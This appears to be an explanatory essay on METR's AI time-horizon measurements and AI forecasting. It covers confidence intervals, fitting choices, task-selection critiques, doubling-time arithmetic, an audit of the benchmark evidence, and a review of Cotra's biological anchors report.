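METR does not publish a 99% horizon. A researcher who co-wrote the original paper estimates, in a note for METR on the method's limits, that measuring one would require about 300 very different tasks at each length. The tasks would also have to be nearly flawless, because if 2% of them were broken, no AI could score above 98%, and every AI's 99% horizon would be zero.

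The 50% in a 50% time horizon is easy to misread, since it could mean that the AI does half of the tasks reliably or every task half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives figures for GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

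### How precise the hours are

METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR computes such intervals by drawing random samples of task families, tasks and attempts from its data, refitting the curve to each sample, and reporting the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The upper bound here is eleven times the lower, which amounts to about fourteen months of progress if horizons double every four months. The paper acknowledges not knowing whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because an unusually hard sample of tasks lowers every model's score.

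The intervals widened as models became too capable for the tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally. The suite had few very long tasks and none over 30 hours, so little data constrained the right-hand side of the curve, and the result came to depend on statistical choices that had hardly mattered before.

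One of those choices, a penalty on large values of β in METR's fitting program, was a mistake. This common technique, called *regularization*, made every curve slightly too shallow, so the curves of strong models stayed above 50% up to longer task lengths. When METR corrected the error on 3 March 2026, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while 80% horizons generally rose.

A researcher at METR then looked for other choices that might matter. One test took Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The altered results are strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the whole curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Other reasonable curves gave 50% horizons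 up to 35% lower for recent models, and 80% horizons up to twice as high.

The choice of tasks matters at least as much. About 15% of the suite is public, and without those tasks Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference comes from a few research problems about making code or a model perform better, which Opus 4.6 is generally good at. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the ones mainly responsible for the difference. METR's researcher concluded that a handful of tasks can change a result substantially.

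When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart on 8 May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current suite. From then on, the old chart could show that models above that level were very good at these tasks, but could not reliably measure how good they were.

### The November 2026 update

METR published the replacement for its old task suite on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence on the abilities that matter most for speeding up AI research. The new suite adds more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the old one.

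Time horizons kept rising on the tasks with checkable answers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. In January, METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since GPT-2, which is growth of about 3.6-fold a year. Whether results from the old and new task suites can be put on one trend line is a separate question.

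The update also tested judgment, meaning work whose quality no program can score. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers graded. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

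Models are also getting better at designing evaluations. METR rates the designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier models were "clearly below" it. That is hard to reconcile with Faisal's statement that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work, or with the finding that none of the designs was useful. Perhaps a design can clear the bar without being useful. Judgment has no equivalent of a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on judgment-heavy tasks to remain hard to establish.

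Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues against the picture in *AI 2027*, welcomed the more creative evaluations. Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks and said that a fuller understanding would take much more work. A plausible reason for the shortfall is that companies train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can recognise success immediately, as in coding and mathematics. Rewarding a model for choosing a good research direction is much harder, because it may take years to find out whether the direction was good.

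### Objections to the measurement

*How to game the METR plot*, an online critique from December 2025, pointed out that the best models of that year had horizons between one and four hours, but METR's original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. The critique's example was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon METR put at 59 minutes even though the model succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. Only six tasks lasted two to four hours, and the model failed them all, which pulled the fitted curve down. Those six were mostly cybersecurity contests, and Anthropic may have avoided training that skill for safety reasons.

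METR's staff did not dispute the shortage, and the paper's author ranked the limited number and range of tasks near the top of the method's weaknesses. Version 1.1 raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and the November suite goes further. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting task design. Estimating how long the tasks take people is cheaper, but less reliable for the long tasks that now decide the result.

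The exponential trend does not seem to depend on METR's choice of a logistic curve. The same critic had suspected that the trend was built into the method, because once METR assumes that curve, any model that solves one more task will seem to continue the trend. In the discussion below the post, a METR employee replaced the logistic curve with a crude straight-line fit and still got exponential growth. Another reader estimated each horizon only from tasks of similar length and got a similar trend, with wider intervals. The critic then leaned towards accepting that the choice of curve didn't matter. The METR employee explained that the growth is exponential because the tasks are spread roughly evenly over a logarithmic scale of length, and models' raw scores on them rise at a roughly steady rate.

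Critics also point out that METR times contractors who have never seen the code before. An engineer who works on the program every day would usually fix it faster. METR agrees that its times probably overstate how long the work takes an expert, and it recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer. The best engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster still.

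Another choice shortens the estimated time horizons instead. METR averages only people's successful attempts, so if three people finish a task in two hours and a fourth gives up after six, the six hours aren't counted. METR left out failed attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. When ErnestScribbler (2026) included them in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis whose code was mostly written by AI, horizons rose by 28–47%.

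The timings are also noisy. A METR researcher estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of experts' estimates within a factor of four. These errors don't simply average out, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those recorded as longer than they really are, so a model that solves them gets too much credit. A rough correction lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25–40%, although the researcher warned against relying on those figures.

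Most of these errors affect the length of the horizons far more than their growth rate. If all of METR's human times were twice as long as they should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler found that an error as large as the typical difference between people could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The paper's author also considers the slope of the long-run trend the main result, and the horizon of any particular model much less important.

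An error that grew with task length would be more serious because it would distort the trend. Tom Cunningham of METR points out that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so consistently misjudging their length could create or hide an acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. Testing this requires unpublished METR data, which ErnestScribbler has requested.

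The selection of tasks is harder to defend with statistics. METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two, and this may favour the kinds of work at which AI is about to improve. Each task in HCAST, which supplies most of the tasks longer than a minute, also has a public description. *How to game the METR plot* argues that a company could raise its models' horizon, perhaps unintentionally, by buying training data on the same topics. Many of the tasks were in machine learning and cybersecurity, which OpenAI had openly named as targets for its coding models.

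METR keeps most of its tasks and solutions private, which prevents a model from memorising them but not from being trained on similar ones. The paper's author concedes a deeper difficulty, which is that companies can use anything a program can score for training. METR would have to make its scoreable tasks more realistic than the companies' own training tasks to avoid overstating AI's abilities at all.

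### Whether human time measures difficulty

Even if METR had thousands of tasks and perfect timings, its time horizon would be a good measure of ability only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, which isn't necessarily true. A person takes far longer to multiply two ten-digit numbers than two three-digit numbers, but both are equally easy for a calculator whose display can fit the answers.

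METR's curve assumes that every doubling of the time a human needs for a task adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's data, which cover 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They estimated each task's difficulty from how often the AIs solved it and compared that with the human time. Their model, which let the data determine the relationship, predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's logistic method did.

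The time a task takes humans is a good guide to its difficulty overall, but between about two and thirty minutes, difficulty hardly rises. An AI whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both have improved tenfold on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth itself, and they offer their plots as a check to run whenever somebody adds longer tasks or moves to a new field. The check is especially relevant to METR's new suite, because the relationship between human time and difficulty for tasks of eight to thirty hours may not hold for tasks of a week or more.

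A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* doubted that time horizons in hours mean much, even where the relationship is regular. On METR's tasks, OpenAI's o3 scored about 66%, GPT-5 about 70% and Opus 4.5 about 75%. Converted into horizons, those scores make Opus 4.5 about twice as good as GPT-5 and three times as good as o3. A sceptic could plot the raw scores and report that a year of enormous investment had added another ten points. The commenter doubted that a person who scored 75% would be three times as good an engineer as one who scored 65%.

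One of the paper's authors answered that everyday experience supports the conversion. Each step up in a task's complexity multiplies the time it takes, because larger jobs are made of several smaller ones, as buying groceries consists of driving to the shop, shopping and driving home. The author also pointed to mathematics, where models had mastered increasingly hard competition problems, up to those of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Hours may therefore be a usable measure of difficulty, but they are a poor measure of value. The author agreed that an AI with twice the horizon needn't feel twice as good. It needs help half as often, but each time it has written more code and failed in a more complicated way, so the person needs longer to sort it out. The author guessed that on tasks much longer than the horizon, doubling it might speed up the work by only 1.2 times.

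### Objections to what people infer from it

METR's own staff make many of the complaints about how people use the chart. A manager can't hand over every eight-hour job to an AI with a 50% horizon of eight hours, since some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. The horizon also depends on the kind of work. When METR applied its method to fields other than software, it found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models saw poorly. For a model with a five-hour software horizon, that would be three to eight minutes. The paper's author put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

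METR answers critics who call the trend peculiar to software by saying that horizons in the other fields also grew exponentially, from different starting points. This supports the claim that AI is improving broadly, but a forecaster can't use the software horizon to date the arrival of AI that can do most jobs, because the slowest field might matter most. Human time may also fail to predict difficulty on other tasks. On a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price, which ought to reflect the hours involved, and a model's success rate, and METR's author still doesn't know why.

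Real work is also messier than METR's tasks, because it depends on earlier conversations, other people and unwritten goals. METR found in its original paper that AI did worse on its messier tasks, and in later work that success rates were substantially lower when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its models did worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original suite. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

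*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam (2026), uses a broad index of benchmark scores to estimate the METR-style horizons of recent models, and compares the estimates with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best models of September 2026, Naam's method gives 26.7 hours, while the OpenAI figure works out at about 12 minutes.

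A gap that large is a good reason not to assume that an AI's time horizon on a benchmark will carry over to office work. But as Naam's critics objected, an 80% horizon is very sensitive to tasks that no AI could complete. Suppose that 15% of the tasks employees hand over are impossible, perhaps because a file is missing. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, the AI must then succeed on 94% of the possible ones. With a β of 0.6, its 80% horizon falls to a tenth of its previous length, while its 50% horizon falls by less than half. The two 80% figures could therefore differ enormously without anyone being wrong about the AI's ability.

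The most sweeping objection came from a critic of METR, who argued in the comments at Transformer that the chart should not change anybody's views. The critic said it shows that AI is getting better at software engineering, which everyone knew, but is too noisy to show how fast. The critic also rejected the evidence from other fields because those benchmarks share METR's faults: many of the task times are guesses, and the companies train for all of the benchmarks.

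The critic is right about shared faults, since several benchmarks that companies all train for are not independent confirmations. But the conclusion goes too far. The doubling time barely changes when analysts change the curve or the treatment of human times, so the chart does contain information about the speed of progress on this kind of task. Another commenter asked the critic to write down predictions that METR or another group could test, such as how much faster differently paid people would finish the tasks, and the critic promised to consider it.

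## Checking whether a trend supports a date

The growth rate has held up better under criticism than anything else on METR's chart, and forecasters use it to calculate dates. The calculation takes one line:

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon).

The number of doublings between the current horizon and the target is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio. Suppose the best AI has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the most that METR's January 2026 task suite could measure reliably, and the target is 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. The target is 10.4 times the current horizon, or 3.4 doublings away. Reaching it would take about 12 months at the 3.6-month doubling time reported in November 2026, and about 24 months at the seven-month doubling time in METR's original paper.

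A trend supports a forecast date only if the forecaster has defined the target, the scores are comparable, there is a good reason for the choice of curve, and crossing the threshold would mean what the forecaster says it means.

### How errors move the date

The table shows what happens when one input changes.

| Target, starting from 16 hours | Doublings | Wait at 3.6 months | Wait at 7 months |
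|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours | 3.4 | 12 months | 24 months |
| 167 hours, if the true starting value is 8 hours | 4.4 | 16 months | 31 months |
| 167 hours at 80% success | 6.7 | 24 months | 47 months |
| 2,000 hours, about a working year | 7.0 | 25 months | 49 months |

A twofold error in the starting value moves the forecast date by one doubling time, however far away the target is. ErnestScribbler considered a systematic error of a factor of 2.3, which would move the date by four months at the fast rate or eight at the slow one. An error in the doubling time moves the date more when the target is further away. The fast and slow rates give dates one year apart for the month-long target and two years apart for the year-long one.

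The 80% row assumes that the AI's success rate falls with task length as Claude Opus 4.6's did. That model's 80% horizon was about a tenth of its 50% horizon. Under that assumption, requiring 80% success instead of 50% doubles the wait.

### What a 167-hour horizon would prove

An AI with a 167-hour horizon would succeed about half the time at self-contained, automatically scored software tasks that take a skilled newcomer a month. But the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI covers nearly all the work of every office occupation. The calculation doesn't connect the two, so the forecaster has to supply an argument that does.

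Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, shows that a time horizon in one field can be a very misleading guide to others. Ho cites a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu, who applied METR's approach to chess and found that computers of the early 1990s already had horizons of hours or days. The conversion from chess ratings to hours is speculative, but the comparison is fair because some researchers once thought that solving chess would be a major step towards general intelligence.

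Missing context is another obstacle. Ho gives the example of email. AI can write the text, but it might have to record people's conversations to know what they said at lunch, which would raise privacy problems.

If AI finds other work harder by a constant factor, the forecaster can correct the date by adding a fixed delay. The 33-fold gap that Naam found between benchmark projections and OpenAI's internal horizon is five doublings, which would add 18 months at the fast rate. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October 2026. If that continues, the delay will keep growing. Impossible tasks could explain much of the gap, but they explain the slower growth less easily. Four months is a short period, though, and people have disagreed about this since Ho's article appeared. In its comments, a METR researcher predicted that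 AI would find tasks closer to economic value harder by a constant factor but improve at them at similar rates, while another reader expected slower improvement.

Forecasters can also extrapolate the time horizon to date a milestone narrower than AGI. As Ho notes, *AI 2027* used it to date a "superhuman coder". A month-long horizon is much better evidence for that milestone than for AGI. Forecasting AGI from there requires separate evidence about how much such coders would speed up AI research.

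### When the test changes

METR has replaced its task suite twice, and scores from different versions aren't automatically comparable. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the first change, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The measured time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. Lower scores for older models and higher scores for newer ones made progress look faster, although the models themselves had not changed. The estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though the two estimates used overlapping but not identical sets of models. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, but considers the better suite worth the small change in what it measures.

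Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, measured this stretching with seven systems that METR had tested on both versions. Costa fitted a line to the two sets of horizons on a logarithmic scale and found a slope of 1.206, so two systems one doubling apart on the old suite were about 1.2 doublings apart on the new one. If the new suite had made every horizon 20% longer, the slope would have been 1 and no doubling time would have changed. Dividing the old doubling time of 165 days by 1.206 gives 137 days, close to the 131 that METR found.

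The 95% interval for the slope runs from 1.021 to 1.390. A forecast of 24 months on the old suite would shrink by about two weeks at the lower end and about seven months at the upper end. Seven systems are too few to narrow this range, and Costa concedes that the fit treats the old horizons as exact, which they are not.

Costa then calculated how many shared systems the test would need. With the few now available, a departure from 1 must be about 25% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. To detect a 10% departure as reliably, the test would need about 31 systems for the METR link, or 23 for a link between two other benchmarks, MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro. Both figures assume that the noise and the spread of scores stay the same, and deliberately choosing weak and strong systems could change them considerably. METR would struggle to find 31 systems, since it re-estimated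 only 14 of its 33 models for version 1.1, partly because some old ones were no longer publicly available.

The analyst's choice of scale determines whether MMLU-Pro appears to stretch the differences between systems compared with MMLU. Costa had scores on both tests for six systems. The slope was 0.976, or almost no stretching, on a scale based on the odds of a correct answer, but 1.312 on raw percentages and 1.984 on the logarithm of the percentages. Even a slope near 1 wouldn't prove that the two tests measure the same ability, because MMLU-Pro also has different questions and requires more demanding reasoning.

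A forecaster who continues METR's old trend with results from the November 2026 suite has to make the same check. It helps to look at how many models were tested on both versions and whether those models cover the whole range from weak to strong.

### Seven systems out of 62

Costa first wanted to forecast AI milestones, but turned to auditing the evidence when the forecast proved impossible without strong extra assumptions. Costa had planned to relate ability to *training compute*, the number of calculations used to train a model. Unlike a trend in calendar time, a trend in compute can show what to expect if spending speeds up or slows down. It requires systems for which both ability scores and training compute are public.

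The audit covers evidence up to 12 August 2026 on 62 systems. Of these, 43 have an estimate of training compute and 26 have a METR horizon, but only seven have both. All 35 open-weight systems, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have a compute estimate, but none has a horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 lack a compute estimate, including all those released in 2026. These gaps depend on when a model came out and what its developer chose to disclose, so a forecaster can't treat them as random.

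Costa selected the 62 systems for the intended analysis or for their importance, and calls them "an audit sample, not a census". The record lists four known omissions. The number seven also depends on using METR's version 1.1. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* includes a table of version 1.0 horizons in which 15 models, most of them open-weight, have both figures.

Those extra models don't make training compute look like a good basis for a date. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, from June 2024, was trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations and had a horizon of 2 minutes. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, was trained with about 4.2 × 10²⁴ and had a horizon of 54 minutes. Nearly all of that improvement must have come from something other than training compute, such as better training methods or more computation while answering.

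Costa's other main finding is that 52 of the record's 71 substantive quantitative results, or 73%, came from METR's version 1.1. The 71 are mostly benchmark scores, with a few field experiments and estimates of efficiency or computing resources. The 52 consist of two results for each of the 26 systems with a METR horizon, apparently the 50% and 80% horizons from the same fitted curve, so they are not 52 separate measurements.

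Costa measures the concentration with the Herfindahl index, which economists use for market shares. Adding the squares of the sources' shares gives 0.542. Dividing 1 by that gives 1.85, so although 16 sources contributed to the record, it is as concentrated as if fewer than two equally large sources had supplied all of it.

The 73% describes only Costa's selection. That record was built to compare compute with METR horizons, so it was bound to contain many of them, and Epoch AI's own index draws on benchmark scores for 149 models. But the underlying worry is reasonable, because METR's results share tasks, human timings and a fitting program. A mistake in any of these affects every result, and fifty results with the same mistake look just as consistent as fifty correct ones. Costa doesn't blame METR for this, and wants other groups to run long-term measurements that overlap with METR's.

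### Choosing a curve

METR fitted three curves to the horizons of models released between early 2019 and March 2025. A linear curve adds the same number of minutes to the horizon every year, and an exponential curve multiplies the horizon by the same factor every year. A hyperbolic curve grows like 1 ÷ (*t*₀ − *t*), where *t* is the date, so the horizon becomes infinite at date *t*₀. METR chose the exponential because it fitted much better than the other two.

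METR rejected the logistic curve, the S-shape of growth that slows towards a ceiling, for a different reason. Horizons had shown no sign of slowing, and the early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential. If *x* is the value on an exponential and *K* is the ceiling, the matching logistic curve is

*y* = *x* ÷ (1 + *x*/*K*).

Here are two such curves with very different ceilings:

| Exponential | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 100,000 hours |
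|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 15.7 hours | 16.0 hours |
| 167 hours | 143 hours | 167 hours |
| 10,000 hours | 909 hours | 9,091 hours |

At a time horizon of 16 hours, the exponential and logistic curves differ by less than 2%, while METR's confidence interval for one model can span a factor of ten. Fitting a logistic curve to such data will still produce an estimate of the ceiling, but a slightly different score for one model could change that estimate enormously. The data can't rule out a ceiling either. A sceptic who expects growth to stop at some level needs other evidence, such as limits on the supply of chips, electricity or training data.

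A good fit to the past is also weak evidence about the future, since a flexible enough curve can fit almost anything. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore tested eight curves on data not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the early AI models, measured its error on the later ones, then added one more model to the fit and repeated the process. It did this for METR's horizons, the Epoch Capabilities Index (which combines many benchmarks into one score), and two narrower indices.

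On three of the four measures, curves that speed up predicted better than a single straight line. (The analysis used the logarithms of METR's horizons, so a straight line there means exponential growth.) The best predictor was a pair of lines, one for ordinary models and a steeper one for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Performance jumped once when reasoning models arrived, then improved two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, a set of machine learning puzzles that allows five attempts and no outside tools, a single line predicted best. The other three mostly measure mathematics and programming, the skills companies were training hardest for.

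Epoch AI says it can't pin down a precise growth rate because several accelerating curves predicted about equally well. Its main test looked only six months ahead. Curves that are hard to tell apart over six months can give dates years apart for a distant milestone, especially if one of them, like the superexponential curve in *AI 2027*, has a doubling time that keeps shrinking.

### Choosing which years to fit

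Even a forecaster who settles on an exponential has to decide where the data should start. These are METR's doubling times, with the wait they imply between 16 and 167 hours:

| Models included | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Wait, by version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 22 months |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 15 months |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10 months |

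The 196-day figure for version 1.1 relies on old measurements of the earliest models, which METR did not retest. Changing the starting year alone more than doubles the wait. A long window contains more models, but many were built by methods that companies no longer use. A short window reflects current methods but has so few models that one unusual release can change the slope.

Epoch AI looked for the point when progress on its index changed speed. The best fit put the change in April 2024, when the top score went from rising about 8 points a year to about 15. The 90% intervals run from 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. METR's horizons showed a smaller speed-up of 40%, starting in October 2024. The index analysis used only 17 record-setting models, and it did not test whether a gradual acceleration fit the data better than a sudden one. Epoch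 AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method behind the index, acknowledges that real accelerations may be more continuous.

Forecasters at the start of 2026 therefore had to choose between the recent rate and the long-run one, and the choice depended on why progress had sped up. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because companies had been expanding reinforcement learning from a small base, and spending on it could grow very quickly only until it became a sizable share of all computing costs. This kind of argument is better than simply preferring one period's rate, because it includes a cause for the speedup and a prediction of when that cause will run out.

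In January 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, Cotra had to choose between the long-run trend and the faster recent one to forecast the horizon at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra raised the guess to 24 hours because the recent rate might be the better guide. Within about a month, after METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at around 12 hours, Cotra was calling the forecast much too conservative.

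Forecasts that assume the faster rate aren't always right. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) reviews earlier arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. Progress in 2025 had been faster than the historical rate, but without the very large jump.

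By November 2026 the slowdown had not happened. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. So most of the period that Epoch AI had identified as fast is now the slow baseline. Cotra writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. If progress instead stays at the new rate, the date is later, and the trend so far doesn't show which will happen.

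### Refusing to extrapolate

Forecasters argue that giving no date, to avoid these errors, is also a forecast, usually an unstated assumption that AI will stay much as it is today. That assumption was a poor guide in 2026. By November the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or 40 hours. If hours on the new suite are comparable with hours on the old one, Cotra's forecast of 24 hours was too low by less than one doubling, while a forecast that the horizon would stay at five hours was too low by three doublings.

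The reply works against people who assume nothing will change, but a sceptic can decline to name a date without assuming that. They might expect rapid progress in software and still think the evidence is consistent with AGI arriving in anywhere from three to thirty years. That is also a forecast, with a wide distribution, and the evidence about which curve to use makes it easier to defend than a narrow one.

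Costa accepts forecasts based on imperfect measurements, as long as they show where the extrapolation begins. By Costa's standard, a dated forecast should define its target, say which version of the benchmark it uses, and explain how that version is linked to earlier ones. It should describe the AI's tools and computing budget, say which systems support the trend and which are missing, and disclose how far its sources depend on each other. It should also include a plan, fixed in advance, for testing the method against past data. Few published forecasts would meet all these requirements, but a reader can use the list to find out which parts of the case for a date rest on measurement.

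## Judging quantities that nobody has measured

Some inputs to a forecast have never been measured. For example, nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a transformative AI, because nobody has trained one. A forecaster who projects the growth of computing power still has to estimate how much will be enough.

A forecaster who needs a number that nobody has measured can leave it out, give a range, or use a best guess. A commenter on the online essay *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) recalls having to estimate in 2015 how large the market for carbon fibre in cars would be in 2025. Reasonable assumptions gave answers more than a thousandfold apart, so the commenter published a flowchart of possible developments and responses instead of a figure. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, faced even wider uncertainty but published a date for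 the arrival of transformative AI.

### The biological anchors report

Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), better known as "Bio Anchors", estimates when enough computation will be available to train transformative AI. It measures computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. GPT-3, the most advanced language model at the time, took roughly 10²³ FLOP to train.

Cotra estimated the requirement by comparing AI with biology. Several of these comparisons, or anchors, start from the computing capacity of the human brain and vary how far ahead the AI has to plan, from seconds to years. The largest adds up the computation in the brains of all animals throughout evolution. Cotra weighted the anchors by plausibility and, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, reserved 10% of the weight for the possibility that all of them were much too low. She then estimated how fast better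 algorithms would reduce the requirement, how fast computation would get cheaper, and how much more developers would spend on it.

| Input | What Cotra had to go on | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Computation required, with 2020 methods | Comparisons with brains and evolution | Judged |
| Algorithmic progress | Mainly one study of image recognition | Measured on a different task, then adjusted by judgment |
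| Price of computation | Past prices | Measured, then extrapolated |
| Spending | Past growth and planned data centres | Measured, then extrapolated |

Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, restated the result as a roughly 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. Other inputs that she considered defensible gave very different dates. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists medians of 2090 for her conservative case and 2040 for her aggressive case.

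### The guess that did the damage

For algorithmic progress, Cotra relied mainly on a study in which researchers retrained six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019. The newest needed 44 times less computation than the oldest to reach the same accuracy. The computation required had halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement a year. Cotra expected slower progress towards transformative AI, about 1.3-fold a year, partly because researchers can't directly optimise a task that no model can do yet. She warned that there was "massive room for judgment" here and that she had spent less time on this than on any other main part of the model.

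In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander checks these inputs against later Epoch AI figures compiled by the analyst John Crox. Cotra's forecasts for prices and spending were fairly close, but algorithms improved faster than Cotra forecast, about threefold a year. Because of this and some smaller errors in the same direction, *effective computation*, the amount available multiplied by how efficiently developers use it, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the forecast 3.6-fold.

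A simplified calculation shows how much each input matters. Alexander puts the distance the model has to cover at about twelve orders of magnitude (a factor of 10¹²). If growth is constant, covering that distance takes 12 ÷ log₁₀(annual growth factor) years.

| Inputs | Growth per year | Years from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's growth rates | 3.6× | 22 |
| Image-recognition rate without Cotra's adjustment | 4.7× | 18 |
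| Epoch AI's rate of algorithmic progress | 8.3× | 13 |
| All of Epoch AI's rates | 10.7× | 12 |
| Cotra's rates, with a requirement 1,000 times lower | 3.6× | 16 |
| Cotra's rates, with a requirement 1,000 times higher | 3.6× | 27 |

These figures don't reproduce Cotra's dates, because her model averages over a wide distribution of requirements. But they show that most of the error from algorithmic progress came from the measurement she used rather than from her adjustment to it. The measurement was taken on the wrong task. According to Alexander, later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 image classifier was easy by 2019.

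In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on catastrophic risks. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, put some of the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model but kept Cotra's distribution for the computation required. The estimated chance that developers could afford enough computation by 2050 fell from about 46% to about 20%. Two sets of careful people using the same model and anchors therefore differed by more than a factor of two.

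### Is a poor guess better than none?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). The essay is an imaginary dialogue that begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 projected human-level AI for around 2010. Yudkowsky objected that the computation required depends on how people eventually build AGI, which they won't know until they are close to building it. In his view, the brain's computation is therefore very weak evidence about the date. He also thought 2050 was too late, because he expected that either existing methods would succeed sooner or researchers would find better ones before then.

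Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, had defended the report two weeks earlier in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021). He accepted most of the specific criticisms but argued that the model helps set rough limits. A breakthrough could bring transformative AI much sooner, and a shortage of suitable training data could delay it. His later *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* describes the model as a tool for informing timelines rather than a complete forecast.

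This is a reasonable way to use the model, but people also used it to predict a specific date. Cotra herself wrote that its results were roughly close to her overall probabilities at the time.

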